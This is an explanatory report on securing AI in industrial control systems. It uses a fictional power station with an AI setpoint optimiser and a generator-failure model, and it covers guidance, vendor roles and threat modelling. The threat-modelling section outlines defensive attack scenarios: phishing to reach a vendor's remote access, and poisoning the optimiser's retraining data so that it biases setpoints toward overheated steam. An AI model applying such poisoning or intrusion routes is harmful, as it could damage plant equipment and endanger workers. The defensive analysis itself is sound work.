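# Secure AI development for industrial control systems and the responsibilities of vendors

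## Industrial control systems, the AI used in them and the companies involved

Industrial control systems are the computers, instruments and networks that run physical processes such as power generation and water treatment. They form the main part of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, including building automation and electronic door locks. The companies that own or run the plants, called operators here, have used automatic control and statistics for decades. They are now adding machine-learning models, language-model assistants and AI agents, most of which come from outside companies. Secure AI development here means designing, testing, connecting and maintaining these AI systems so that they don't cause damage, whether through an attack or an ordinary fault. Operators and their suppliers share this work.

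The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre wrote the main government guidance on the subject, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Seven other bodies joined them in issuing it on 3 December 2025: the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the national cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Under its four principles, operators should understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in operational technology, set up governance and testing for it, and build in oversight and failsafes. NSA (2025) put the second principle more bluntly, advising operators to add AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing legal duties. It names BP and five network or security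 companies as contributors. No major maker of control systems is named, although much of the text concerns what such makers should disclose.

### The control loop

A fictional power station will serve as a running example. A gas-fired boiler turns water into steam, the steam drives a turbine, and the turbine turns a generator. The steam should reach the turbine at about 540 °C. Hotter steam gives more electricity for the same fuel, but it wears out the boiler tubes and turbine blades sooner.

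A control loop holds that temperature. A sensor in the steam pipe measures it and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment in a fixed cycle. The PLC compares the reading with the setpoint, the target value of 540 °C. If the steam is too hot, the PLC opens an actuator, here a valve that sprays cooling water into the pipe. The steam cools, the sensor sends a lower reading, and the PLC closes the valve a little. Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023), in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, the standard US government reference, call this a closed loop because the output affects the next input. (The US standards institute NIST, which publishes the guide, took comments on a draft fourth revision, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), until 30 November 2026, so the 2023 edition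 is still the final text.)

Many controllers use a rule with three terms to decide how far to open a valve. If the error e is the measured temperature minus the setpoint, the valve position is K₁·e + K₂·(the sum of e over time) + K₃·(the rate at which e is changing). The first term reacts to the present error, the second removes an error that persists, and the third damps a swing before it grows. Engineers tune the three constants when they commission the plant and then mostly leave them unchanged.

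*From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how most PLCs in service run such a rule. The PLC repeats a scan cycle in which it reads its inputs, runs its program once and sets its outputs. Engineers write the program in software specific to the PLC's maker, and the program stays largely unchanged while the plant runs. Loop times range from milliseconds to minutes.

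Loops can also be nested, with an outer loop choosing the setpoint of an inner one. The first of the station's two AI systems, the temperature optimiser, acts as an outer loop. It is a machine-learning model that takes the station's load and the state of the boiler as inputs and writes a new steam-temperature setpoint every few minutes. Sending values or commands into the control system in this way is called write-back. The optimiser never moves the valve, which remains the PLC's job. This gives limited protection, because the PLC will hold a bad setpoint just as precisely as a good one.

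The station's other AI system, the generator model, runs in a vendor's cloud and predicts generator failures from measurements such as vibration, temperature and voltage. Its target is 30 days' warning, a figure that CISA uses in a similar worked example. Its predictions go to maintenance planners, and it sends nothing back to the control system.

### Supervision, history and the safety system

Supervisory systems sit above the PLCs. A single site such as a refinery or power station usually has a distributed control system, which sends setpoints to the local controllers and collects their data. Pipelines, water networks and electricity grids cover larger areas, so their operators use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), in which a control centre polls distant field sites, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds. In both cases, control-room operators watch and adjust the process through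 screens called human-machine interfaces, and a database called a historian stores the plant's measurements over time. The historian is the obvious source of training data for an AI developer, and the generator model learned from years of historian data.

Stouffer and colleagues describe the best-known type of safety system, the safety instrumented system, as a set of sensors, logic solvers and actuators whose one purpose is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold fixed in advance. At the fictional station, it cuts the fuel and trips the turbine if the steam gets dangerously hot, whatever the PLC or the optimiser is doing. Engineers traditionally kept such a system physically and logically separate, so that a failure in ordinary control could not disable it. Some modern products let the two communicate, or combine them in one device from one vendor. That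 gives the control room a better view of the safety system but removes some of the independence that made it worth having. This independence matters a great deal when an AI system has write-back, because the safety system may be the only thing left that can stop a wrong setpoint from bursting a pipe.

### Levels, zones and conduits

Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the machinery at level 0 to the company's business networks at level 5. CISA lists uses of AI for each level, treating levels 4 and 5 together.

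| Purdue level | At the fictional station | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Steam sensors, spray valve | Sensor readings become training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs | A small pre-trained model inside a controller detects abnormal readings |
| 2: local supervision | Distributed control system, control-room screens | A model looks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the control-room operator |
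| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian, the optimiser's server | A model predicts maintenance needs from historian data |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Maintenance planning, head office | A language model or agent speeds up business workflows; analytics search plant and office data together for signs of intrusion |

Predictive models mostly work at levels 0 to 3. Language models mostly work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data the operator has exported from the plant.

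The levels also guide network security. Stouffer and colleagues recommend firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot reach a PLC directly, and suggest a buffer network at the boundaries. A cloud-hosted model is hard to fit into this scheme. The generator model's data start at level 0 and end in another company's data centre, which is outside the hierarchy.

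Purdue levels group equipment by function, while zones group it by how much protection it needs. *How to Define Zones and Conduits*, a blog post by Maximillian Kon for the automation security alliance ISAGCA, defines a zone as a group of assets with the same cybersecurity requirements. In the ISA/IEC 62443 family of industrial security standards, the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2020) defines a conduit as a logical grouping of communication channels that share security requirements and connect two or more zones. Kon's definition of a conduit is slightly different, since it covers the communication equipment rather than the channels and also allows conduits between machines inside a single zone.

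At the station, the safety controller and the PLCs do similar work at a similar level but belong in different zones, because a compromise of the safety controller would be far worse. The optimiser's server should have its own zone because an outside company updates it. The connection from the historian to the generator model's cloud is a conduit. Under ISA's method, the operator assesses the risk of each zone and conduit separately and sets a target security level for each, so the operator has to add any new AI connection to the assessment, even if the model only reads data.

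### Why ordinary software practice fits poorly

Software companies can release an update and withdraw it the same day, but this is rarely practical in a power station. Control equipment commonly lasts 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office computers, according to Stouffer and colleagues. A supplier that replaces its AI model every year could therefore release a dozen versions during the life of one PLC. Some old equipment runs operating systems that no longer receive security fixes, and some has too little memory for encryption or proper logging.

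Updates are slow because many processes run continuously, so operators have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and because both the vendor and the operator need to test a change thoroughly before it is installed. Even restarting a component, a common first step in office IT, may be unacceptable. Routine security checks can also do harm, since an ordinary network scan may knock an old controller offline.

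In an office a late answer is an annoyance, but a control loop that needs a response within a fraction of a second can become unstable without it. There is no guarantee that a model in a distant data centre will respond that quickly, which rules out the cloud for fast loops. The delay matters only moderately for the optimiser, which has minutes to respond, and hardly at all for the generator model, whose warnings concern next month.

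Above all, errors have physical effects. A bad recommendation on a shopping site costs a sale, whereas a bad setpoint can injure somebody.

### Safety and security

Safety and security are separate aims in this field. Functional safety protects people and property from harm caused by malfunctioning equipment. Security, or cybersecurity, protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and of the systems that handle it. Security usually supports safety, since an intruder who can change setpoints is a danger to staff.

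Safety and security can conflict over access. For example, a control-room operator may need to override the optimiser because the steam temperature is climbing, but the system has locked the account after several mistyped passwords. The lock works as a security measure, but it also keeps the operator from responding. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with US government partners, is a guide to verifying every request for access instead of trusting whoever is already inside the network. It calls emergency access non-negotiable and suggests short-lived, strictly audited "break-glass" accounts that people can open in an emergency. Attackers could steal these accounts, so they add a security risk. Where no compromise is possible, Stouffer and colleagues put safety first, writing that "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

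### Kinds of AI

The legal definition of AI that CISA borrows from US law is very broad. It covers systems that use machine and human inputs to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. On that reading factories have had AI for decades, and CISA does count ladder logic, a traditional way of programming PLCs, as AI that does not learn. Its guidance concentrates on three newer kinds. (The vocabulary is also shifting. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US executive agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports, so later federal documents may use that name for the same technologies.)

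Both of the station's AI systems are predictive models, which learn a relationship from past data and apply it to new readings. A predictive model's output is narrow, such as a probability of failure or a temperature, so it is fairly easy to compare with what later happened.

A language-model assistant produces text in response to requests in ordinary language. An engineer might ask one to summarise a maintenance manual or draft PLC code. Its developers usually build in some randomness, so it can give different answers to the same question. It can also produce plausible but false statements. For these reasons, CISA says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

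An agent takes actions on its own, often with a language model choosing the steps. In a small demonstration, Liu and colleagues described a sorting task in text to an agent running on the DeepSeek V4 language model. The agent wrote the control program, installed it on a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) and ran it without further help. When they added a camera and several types of product, it revised the program. Three coloured lights stood in for the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm, so the experiment did not show how such a program would behave with real machinery and real deadlines. The agent wrote the logic, but fixed logic drove the outputs because the researchers considered direct real-time control by AI too risky. By their account, most industrial AI remains an addition to a conventional control system.

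A plant's safety depends more on what a model's output can affect than on the kind of model. The generator model and the optimiser may use very similar mathematics. If the generator model is wrong, the operator replaces a sound part too early or misses a failing one, but people have time to question the prediction first. The optimiser directly influences control, and CISA advises caution with such AI because problems can escalate before anyone in the control room notices.

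### The companies

The operator of the fictional station deals with four other companies. The OT vendor made the control system. It also built the generator model and sells it as a subscription, so it is the AI supplier for that product too. It runs the model on computers rented from a cloud host, with which the operator may have no contract. The optimiser comes from a separate AI supplier that makes no control equipment. An integrator, which assembles products from several vendors into a working system, installed the optimiser's server and connected it to the OT vendor's control system.

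Responsibility is hard to assign where these products connect. If the optimiser writes a harmful setpoint, the fault might lie in the AI supplier's model, the integrator's connection, the OT vendor's control-system update, or the operator's decision to allow write-back. Adding the optimiser can also put support at risk. Stouffer and colleagues note that service for OT sometimes comes from a single vendor, and that an operator can lose it by installing third-party software without that vendor's approval. The operator therefore needs the vendor's agreement before connecting it to the control system, even though the vendor had no part in making the optimiser and may sell a rival product.

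CISA compares the situation to cloud computing, where the customer and provider each secure part of the system, and tells operators to define every supplier's role and communicate it clearly. Stouffer and colleagues still hold the operator's senior executives completely responsible for the cybersecurity of an OT system and for any safety incident that a cyber incident causes. Those executives may not always know that they are responsible for an AI system, because some OT devices now come with AI built in. These devices may also need an internet connection to work.

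## Deciding to use AI and dividing the work

An operator considering AI for a plant usually already has a working method. CISA advises operators to check whether an established method meets the need before they try something newer and more complex, and to compare the options on security, performance, complexity, cost and effect on safety. The comparison should include upkeep, since the operator may have to pay for extra servers, security equipment to protect them, and staff who can tell when the model has gone wrong for as long as the AI system runs.

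At the fictional station, the established alternative to the generator model is a set of fixed alarm limits plus a routine inspection every six months. If vibration at a bearing passes a certain level, an alarm sounds. This system is cheap, everybody understands it, and it works without a network connection. However, each limit applies to only one measurement. A bearing that runs slightly warm and vibrates slightly more than usual may be failing even though neither reading crosses its limit. A model trained on years of historian data might catch the combination. The operator can check this before buying by having the vendor run the model on old records and counting the failures it catches that the alarms missed.

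The optimiser has a stronger conventional alternative. Engineers could work out the best steam temperature for each load once, offline, and store the results in the control system as a table of setpoints. The table never changes by itself, and an engineer can read every value before it goes live. The optimiser can beat it only where the best temperature depends on something the table leaves out, such as how much soot has built up in the boiler since the last cleaning. If the table would capture four-fifths of the fuel saving, the operator is giving an outside company's model write-back to gain the last fifth. That may still be worthwhile in a large station, but the table is the fair comparison, because almost any method will look good next to a fixed setpoint of 540 °C.

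### The generator case

CISA includes a fictional assessment of predictive maintenance for an industrial generator, which is where the station's target of 30 days' warning comes from. The model must have access to past sensor readings and maintenance records, process large amounts of data in near-real time and detect failures reliably. Three further requirements concern safety and security:

- The operator protects the collected data in transit and in storage, and logs any access or change.
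- Data collection stays within a threshold of 80% of network bandwidth.
- False alarms are rare, and every alarm carries enough context for somebody to act on it.

The project succeeds if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness improves by 10%. (The last is a standard manufacturing measure. It multiplies the share of planned time that a machine runs by its speed and the quality of its output, each as a fraction of the ideal.)

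CISA's 80% bandwidth limit matters because control messages may share the network with the data for the model. The wording is unclear about whether the limit applies to data collection alone or to all traffic together. On a link that carries 100 megabits per second, the first reading would let data collection use up to 80. If other traffic already uses 30, the link could overload. The second reading would prevent this by limiting all traffic to 80, so the operator should write down which reading it is using.

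The case also doesn't give the baseline needed to interpret its percentages. Suppose the generator is down unexpectedly for 100 hours a year, so that a 25% cut saves 25 hours. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which unplanned downtime cost a mean of $288,563 an hour. At that rate, the model saves about $7.2 million a year. But if better alarm limits alone would have saved 15 hours, the model adds only the other 10, worth $2.9 million. A few very expensive sites can also raise the mean. If an hour costs this station a tenth as much, the model's own contribution falls to about $290,000, and the subscription, connection and staff time could cost that much.

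The success targets don't fit together very well either. If the generator is idle 10% of the time, cutting that downtime by a quarter raises its running time from 90% to 92.5%, an improvement of less than 3%. For the same cut alone to improve overall effectiveness by 10%, the generator would have to start out idle about 29% of the time. Otherwise the rest of the gain must come from running it faster or better, and it isn't obvious how a failure warning would do that. An operator that copied all three targets into a contract could end up with a model that meets the downtime target and still counts as a failure.

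The most serious gap is in the line on risk, where CISA mentions only that the operator might replace equipment too early. It leaves out the costlier error, in which the model misses a coming failure. A missed failure becomes more likely to do damage over time, because staff who have come to trust the model may inspect the machine less often. (CISA warns about overreliance elsewhere in the guidance.) The operator should therefore keep the alarm limits and at least some of the inspections, which reduces the saving in maintenance costs.

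A requirement for "rare" false alarms also needs a number. Suppose the generator fails once in ten years and the model checks it every month. Only one of the 120 checks should produce a warning. If the model gives a false warning in 5% of the other 119 months, the planners get about six false warnings for every true one, even if the model never misses a failure. At 0.5%, they get fewer than one. The planners would probably learn to ignore the first model, though a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate.

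The case also omits the AI system's price, what happens if the vendor withdraws it, and a comparison with a simpler method, which CISA recommends making just before the case. It lists the operations team, the maintenance staff and the equipment's owners as stakeholders, which leaves the security team and the vendor out of the decision. These omissions are forgivable in a one-page illustration, but an operator using the case as a template would need to fill them in. For the optimiser, the first risk listed would have to be damage to the boiler.

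Better wording for such requirements may become available. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes a profile that NIST is developing to help operators communicate their needs to developers and suppliers. Two of its examples resemble the station's systems. The first is plant monitoring that detects conditions outside the range in which the model has been verified. The generator model would then flag its own predictions as doubtful when the machine runs at an unfamiliar load. The second is an optimiser that degrades gracefully in adverse conditions and alerts human supervisors. At the station, it could return to 540 °C and sound an alert when a sensor fails. The note is only a plan and does not yet include thresholds that an operator could adopt.

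### Buying, building or adapting

CISA distinguishes three ways to obtain an AI system: buying a finished product, developing one in house, and working with a vendor to adapt an existing one. The station bought the generator model as a finished product. For the optimiser, the supplier adapted a general boiler model by tuning it to the station's data.

| | Buy | Build | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Supplier decides the design and the updates | Operator decides nearly everything | Supplier controls the base model, operator shapes the local version |
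| Skills the operator needs | Enough to judge a product and check its output | Data science, software security and process engineering, for as long as the system runs | Process engineering, and enough data science to test the result |
| Access to the model | Usually its outputs only | Full | Varies with the contract; often the tuned model without the original training data |
| Dependence on the vendor | High | Low for the model, unchanged for the control equipment | High whenever the base model changes |

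Buying makes sense for the generator model because failures are rare. One station may have seen two generator failures in twenty years, far too few for even a skilled in-house team to train a model on, while a vendor may hold records from hundreds of machines. But the operator gets a model it can't inspect and sends plant data to the company that runs it.

CISA slightly overstates the case when it says that building an AI system in-house gives the operator complete control over design and implementation, because an in-house team will probably use open-source software and may start from somebody else's pre-trained model. Building also replaces dependence on a vendor with dependence on a few employees. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation, surveyed 696 practitioners in 2026 about industrial security in general. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT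 will survive a cyberattack* (2026), 68% of them said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk. An optimiser built in-house would add to that problem if the employee who wrote it had left.

The first big update to an adapted system is difficult because the station's tuning no longer fits the supplier's new base model, so somebody has to repeat the tuning and the tests. If the operator declines the update, it keeps a version that the supplier may soon stop supporting. The operator should agree with the supplier on who pays for the repeated work before the first version is installed.

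Dependence on vendors is already high without AI. In the same SANS survey, 10% of respondents said they could operate indefinitely if their main automation vendor disappeared, and 58% said they would be down within a year. These figures are respondents' own estimates about an event that most have never experienced. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that only a fifth had a fully functional programme for managing third-party risk.

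Losing an AI supplier need not be as bad as losing the maker of the control system, provided that the operator keeps the older method in working order. The planners can go back to alarm limits and inspections, and the PLC to a fixed setpoint or a table. Returning to ordinary automation is also more realistic than returning to manual control. Only 15% of the SANS respondents said they could sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know. An operator that stops maintaining the old automation because the AI works well loses its best fallback.

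### A division of tasks

CISA divides the life of an AI system into secure design, procurement or development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Retirement should be a separate stage, because network connections and copies of data can remain after a contract ends. CISA wants clear roles partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident, but it doesn't give an example of a completed assignment of roles.

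The two tables below give one for the fictional station. "Approves" means work stops until that party agrees, and "gets notice" means somebody has to inform that party. Every other entry is work the party does itself. The OT vendor appears twice in the first table because different teams within the company may handle the control system and the model.

**Generator model**

| Stage | Operator | OT vendor: controls team | OT vendor: AI team | Integrator | Cloud host |
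|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Approves the purpose and the list of data to send | Gets notice of the data needed | Designs the model | No part | Gets notice of where data may be stored |
| Procurement | Tests the model on old records; approves the purchase | Gets notice of the purchase | Trains the model; supplies test results | No part | Supplies computers |
| Deployment | Opens the outbound connection; approves the start | Approves the link to the historian | Starts the service | No part | Gets notice of the expected load |
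| Operation | Compares predictions with outcomes; gets notice of updates | Gets notice of suspected sensor faults | Monitors and updates the model | No part | Keeps the computers running and secure |
| Retirement | Approves the end date; closes the connection | Gets notice | Deletes the station's data | No part | Erases its copies |

**Temperature optimiser**

| Stage | Operator | OT vendor | AI supplier | Integrator | Cloud host |
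|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Sets the purpose and limits; approves the design | Approves the planned link to its control system | Designs the model | Designs the link | No part |
| Development | Supplies data and process knowledge; approves the test results | Gets notice of the values the model will write | Adapts the model to the boiler | Gets notice of inputs and outputs | No part |
| Deployment | Approves write-back | Approves the finished link | Installs the model | Installs the server and the link | No part |
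| Operation | Supervises the model; approves every update | Gets notice before updates | Prepares and tests updates | Checks the link after any change | No part |
| Retirement | Approves the end date; restores the old setpoint | Gets notice | Gives up its remote access | Removes the link | No part |

The biggest difference is in the row for operation. The vendor may update the generator model without the operator's approval, because the planners have weeks to question bad advice. The operator still needs to be told, or it won't know why the warnings have suddenly doubled. A bad update to the optimiser could affect the steam within minutes, so the operator should approve any change before it is made.

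The OT vendor's position differs too. For the generator model, one of its teams approves a link that another team wants to sell, so the operator shouldn't treat that approval as an independent check. For the optimiser, the vendor's approval does add an independent check, but a vendor with a rival product has a reason to refuse or delay. The operator can ask the vendor to put its technical reasons for a refusal in writing.

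Notices are the part most likely to fail. Suppose five companies are involved and only four of the ten possible pairs have contracts: the operator has one each with the OT vendor, the AI supplier and the integrator, and the OT vendor has one with the cloud host. The OT vendor then releases a control-system update that changes the unit of a pressure reading the optimiser uses as an input. The AI supplier has no contract with the OT vendor and is not told, so its model starts using a number that is wrong by a constant factor. The warning can reach the supplier only through the operator, and only if somebody there knows that the optimiser uses the reading. The operator therefore needs a named employee who receives all such notices and passes them on. CISA adds a less familiar kind of notice, in which an AI vendor discloses any sign that its model can give improper advice or take inappropriate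 action, even if there is no conventional software vulnerability.

### How many operators know what their AI can do

Few operators seem to have mapped their AI systems this carefully. The most direct evidence comes from a second SANS survey, written up by SANS instructor Michael Hoffman, which had a different subject and different respondents from the survey of 696 practitioners. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026), 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational AI deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. For another 26%, respondents weren't sure whether the system could write back.

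Multiplying 37% by 26% suggests that roughly one organisation in ten has AI with write-back, although the 37% includes pilots and the 26% may not. Neither the article nor the announcement of SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) gives the number of respondents, so the precision is hard to judge. If only 50 respondents had operational deployments, for example, sampling error alone could move the 26% by about 12 points either way. The survey also had a sponsor, and SANS billed a marketing director from the security company OPSWAT as co-presenter of the results. People who answer a survey on AI threats may worry more about the subject than their colleagues do, but it is hard to see why that would make them less certain about their own equipment.

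Help Net Security also reports that this uncertainty arises because the AI platform, its hosting and the control equipment typically come from different companies, none of which documents whether the combination can send commands to the controls. The AI platform's developers know whether their software can issue a write command, the cloud host knows which connections are open, and the automation vendor knows which accounts its controllers accept commands from. A command succeeds only if all three parts allow it, so each company can describe its own part accurately without anyone knowing whether the combined system can send commands.

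The generator model could have this problem even though it is supposed to send nothing back. If the historian's connection allows traffic in both directions and uses an account with write permission, a path back exists even if no one has ever used it. The operator can check by getting a written answer from each company and then trying to send a harmless test value on equipment that is not running the plant.

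A survey by Takepoint Research is consistent with this. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that only 11.9% of respondents had drawn up and reviewed a formal map of the AI decisions that could directly disrupt the physical process, safety systems or continued operation. Nozomi sells industrial security products and co-sponsored the survey, so it benefits from alarming results. Some respondents may also have had no such AI to map.

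Estimates of how common industrial AI is vary widely. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) puts 41% of organisations at broad deployment across several sites and 20% at mature, scaled deployment, for a total of 61%. Another 25% were at an early stage in selected areas, and 14% were exploring or piloting. These groups add up to 100%, so the sample included no organisations without AI activity, either because Cisco surveyed only companies interested in AI or because the question had no option for the rest. Cisco surveyed more than 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI* (2026). Its definition of industrial AI includes uses such as quality inspection, which need not involve a control loop. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, only 19% used AI in four or more operational areas. The SANS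 figure of 37% is the most relevant to plant control because SANS asked the narrowest question.

### Who should carry the burden

In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI adoption in US critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks. People in the field disagree about whether manufacturers (both OT vendors and AI suppliers) or operators should do most of the work to close that gap.

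The main argument for making manufacturers responsible for security is that one fix can protect many plants. Suppose 500 plants use the same optimiser, and it has a flaw that lets an intruder replace the model file. The manufacturer might need 200 hours to fix it. If each plant needed 20 hours to find and contain the flaw itself, the total would be 10,000 hours, and some plants would never do it. The manufacturer also has the source code, the training data and the people who built the model, which a typical waterworks lacks. CISA leans towards this view when it urges operators to demand products that are secure by design. But such demands work only if the customer has bargaining power, and a small utility that buys one licence has very little. Supporters of this view can reasonably conclude that manufacturers should have to provide these protections to every customer, whether or not the customer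 knows to ask for them.

Those who put the burden on operators point to their knowledge of the physical process. The AI supplier may know boilers in general, but only the station's engineers know that one section of tube has worn thin and should stay 10 °C cooler than the design allows. Operators also decide when the plant can stop for an update and whether the model can send changes to the control system at all. CISA supports this side too, stating that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety.

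Several industry figures hold a similar view in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, a large maker of control equipment, says that AI doesn't fundamentally change how companies should manage cybersecurity, and his colleague Lauren Blocker recommends inventories of equipment and tight limits on accounts. Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty tells organisations to validate third-party models before deploying them. Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, expects little risk from embedded AI in a plant that follows ISA/IEC 62443, because the zone's rules would block any communication the operator hasn't explicitly allowed.

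The magazine's readers run food plants, which partly explains why the advice is all about what plants can do. Rockwell and Claroty also have products to sell them. Reynolds is right about unwanted connections, but his argument doesn't cover the optimiser, because the operator has allowed its connection to the PLC. Sending a bad setpoint over that connection wouldn't break any rule. Tufts' advice is hard to follow for a bought model, since the operator can test the outputs but usually can't examine the training data or the model itself.

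Defenders of the operator's role have a good reply to the argument from scale, which is that a fix the vendor writes once still has to be installed in 500 different plants. A change that is harmless in 499 of them may trip the turbine in the last, so someone who knows the plant has to test it. Making vendors responsible for every outcome could also lead them to withdraw support for older equipment or forbid useful applications that they can't supervise.

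Critics of the manufacturers can answer that local knowledge justifies giving operators only the tasks that depend on it. An engineer may know that a tube is worn, but that is no reason to make them discover an undocumented connection or a default password. Without knowing anything about the station's boiler, a supplier can ship the optimiser with write-back switched off, document the range of conditions in which it tested the model, and provide a way to disable the AI without stopping the plant. Engineers also need to know that tested range to set sensible limits on the model.

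This last argument seems the strongest, because under it, each task goes to whoever has the means to do it. The manufacturer should handle flaws that are the same in every copy, and the operator should handle hazards that depend on the particular plant. The path between the products fits neither description, since it exists at only one site but depends on facts that several companies hold. At the fictional station, the operator should keep the document that describes the path, because only the operator deals with all three of the other parties: the OT vendor, the AI supplier and the integrator. Each supplier should have to provide the facts about its own part. Who pays if the document is wrong depends on the contract and the law.

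Small operators may struggle even with this reduced share. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* makes 18 recommendations to the US Congress and the Administration on baseline security, AI-enabled defences and resilience during disruptions. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure sectors, government and the cybersecurity community. Public money or shared expertise could help a waterworks with no security staff, but somebody there would still have to decide whether a model may change the chlorine dose.

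## Modelling the threats

A threat model is a written account of how a system could cause harm, who or what could set that harm off, and what would stop it. In a plant, the account should start from the physical damage, because catalogues of AI attacks are long and most of the entries have no way of hurting a boiler. Working backwards from the damage takes six steps:

1. List the physical consequences to prevent.
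2. Trace every path by which an AI output or a vendor's connection could contribute to one of them.
3. Name the possible attackers and the access each would have.
4. Match kinds of attack, and ordinary failures, to each path.
5. Rank the paths by consequence and by how easily somebody could reach them.
6. Give each path a safeguard and an owner.

Few operators seem to have got past step 2. In the Takepoint survey of July 2026, 11.9% of respondents had mapped the AI decisions that could affect physical processes. Two security vendors, Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, sponsored the survey with the trade outlet Industrial Cyber. It covered AI for OT cybersecurity, so respondents may have been thinking more of detection tools than of optimisers. Still, many more were worried than prepared. Nozomi Networks reports that 63.9% rated attacks on AI systems or operational data as a top-tier risk or an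 emerging priority. Just over a third had controls to protect their AI tools from manipulation, and only 7.6% were very confident in such controls because they had tested them.

### Consequences and paths

At the fictional station, the engineers who run the boiler should draw up the list of consequences. It might have five entries:

- A steam pipe bursts and injures somebody.
- Slightly overheated steam wears out tubes and blades years early.
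- Steam that is too cool carries water droplets into the turbine and erodes the blades.
- The turbine trips, and the grid loses the station's output without warning.
- The generator fails while running because nobody received a warning or nobody acted on it.

The safety system should prevent a burst, but it does nothing about steam that is 8 °C too hot all year, so the threat model needs a separate entry for the slow damage this causes.

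An analyst can work backwards from that slow damage to its possible causes. The tubes overheat if the PLC holds too high a setpoint. That setpoint can come from the optimiser, an engineer's workstation, or any other source whose commands the PLC accepts. The optimiser can produce it if its model is bad, its inputs are false, or an intruder controls its server. The inputs come from sensors, the model comes from the AI supplier's updates, and the server accepts remote sessions from the supplier's staff. The analyst records which company controls each cause, and stops when the next one is outside everyone's control.

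Threat modelling tends to reveal paths to harm in which the AI works correctly. An intruder who enters through the supplier's remote access can write setpoints from the optimiser's server without touching the model. The AI matters in this case only because someone opened the connection for it. People's decisions can also create such a path, for example when planners postpone an inspection because they trust the generator model.

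### Attackers and their access

Describing attackers by what they can access is more useful than describing them by who they are, because a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service with the same stolen password can open the same session.

- A complete outsider can send emails and documents and publish web pages.
- A thief with a vendor's credentials can do whatever the vendor's technician can do.
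- An intruder at the AI supplier or cloud host can change models, updates or predictions, possibly for every customer at once.
- An intruder on the plant network can read sensor traffic and perhaps alter it.
- An employee or contractor may have several of these kinds of access already.

AI has made it easier to move up this list. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* that AI speeds up familiar methods of attacking OT, such as researching a site from public documents and writing believable messages, but adds no new category of attack. In his example, an engineer gets a maintenance notice that names a plausible firmware update and types a password into a fake portal. The attacker then logs in through the vendor's remote-access gateway. In a simulated factory with 74 devices, attackers who followed this route reached the physical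 process in 24.7% of episodes against fixed defences and in 3.3% against the adaptive defence he proposes. The percentages depend on how he programmed the simulated attackers, so they are weak evidence of how often a real break-in would succeed. The route itself is realistic, and the station's optimiser is more exposed to it than to any other.

### What the frameworks add

Four published frameworks help match attacks to paths. An intruder could corrupt the records that the AI supplier uses to retrain the optimiser, so that the new version is biased towards steam that is too hot.

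IEC 62443-3-2 is the part of the ISA/IEC 62443 family on risk assessment. The analyst uses it to identify the zones and conduits that the attack would cross, here those of the historian and the optimiser's server, and to work out the worst outcome if nothing stopped the attack. The standard does not list ways to corrupt a model.

ATT&CK for ICS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attackers' behaviour in industrial systems, describes how the intruder could reach the historian and what he could do afterwards. Ghanem uses it to break his scenario into recognised behaviours, including the use of valid accounts, remote services and unauthorised program downloads. A security team can then check whether it would detect each one.

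ATLAS, also from MITRE, catalogues attacks on AI systems, including the corruption of training data. CISA recommends using ATLAS alongside ATT&CK, but its example uses the ATT&CK matrix for enterprise networks. An operator that followed the example exactly would have good coverage of attacks on the office network and the model but none of attacks on the boiler, so it should use the industrial matrix too.

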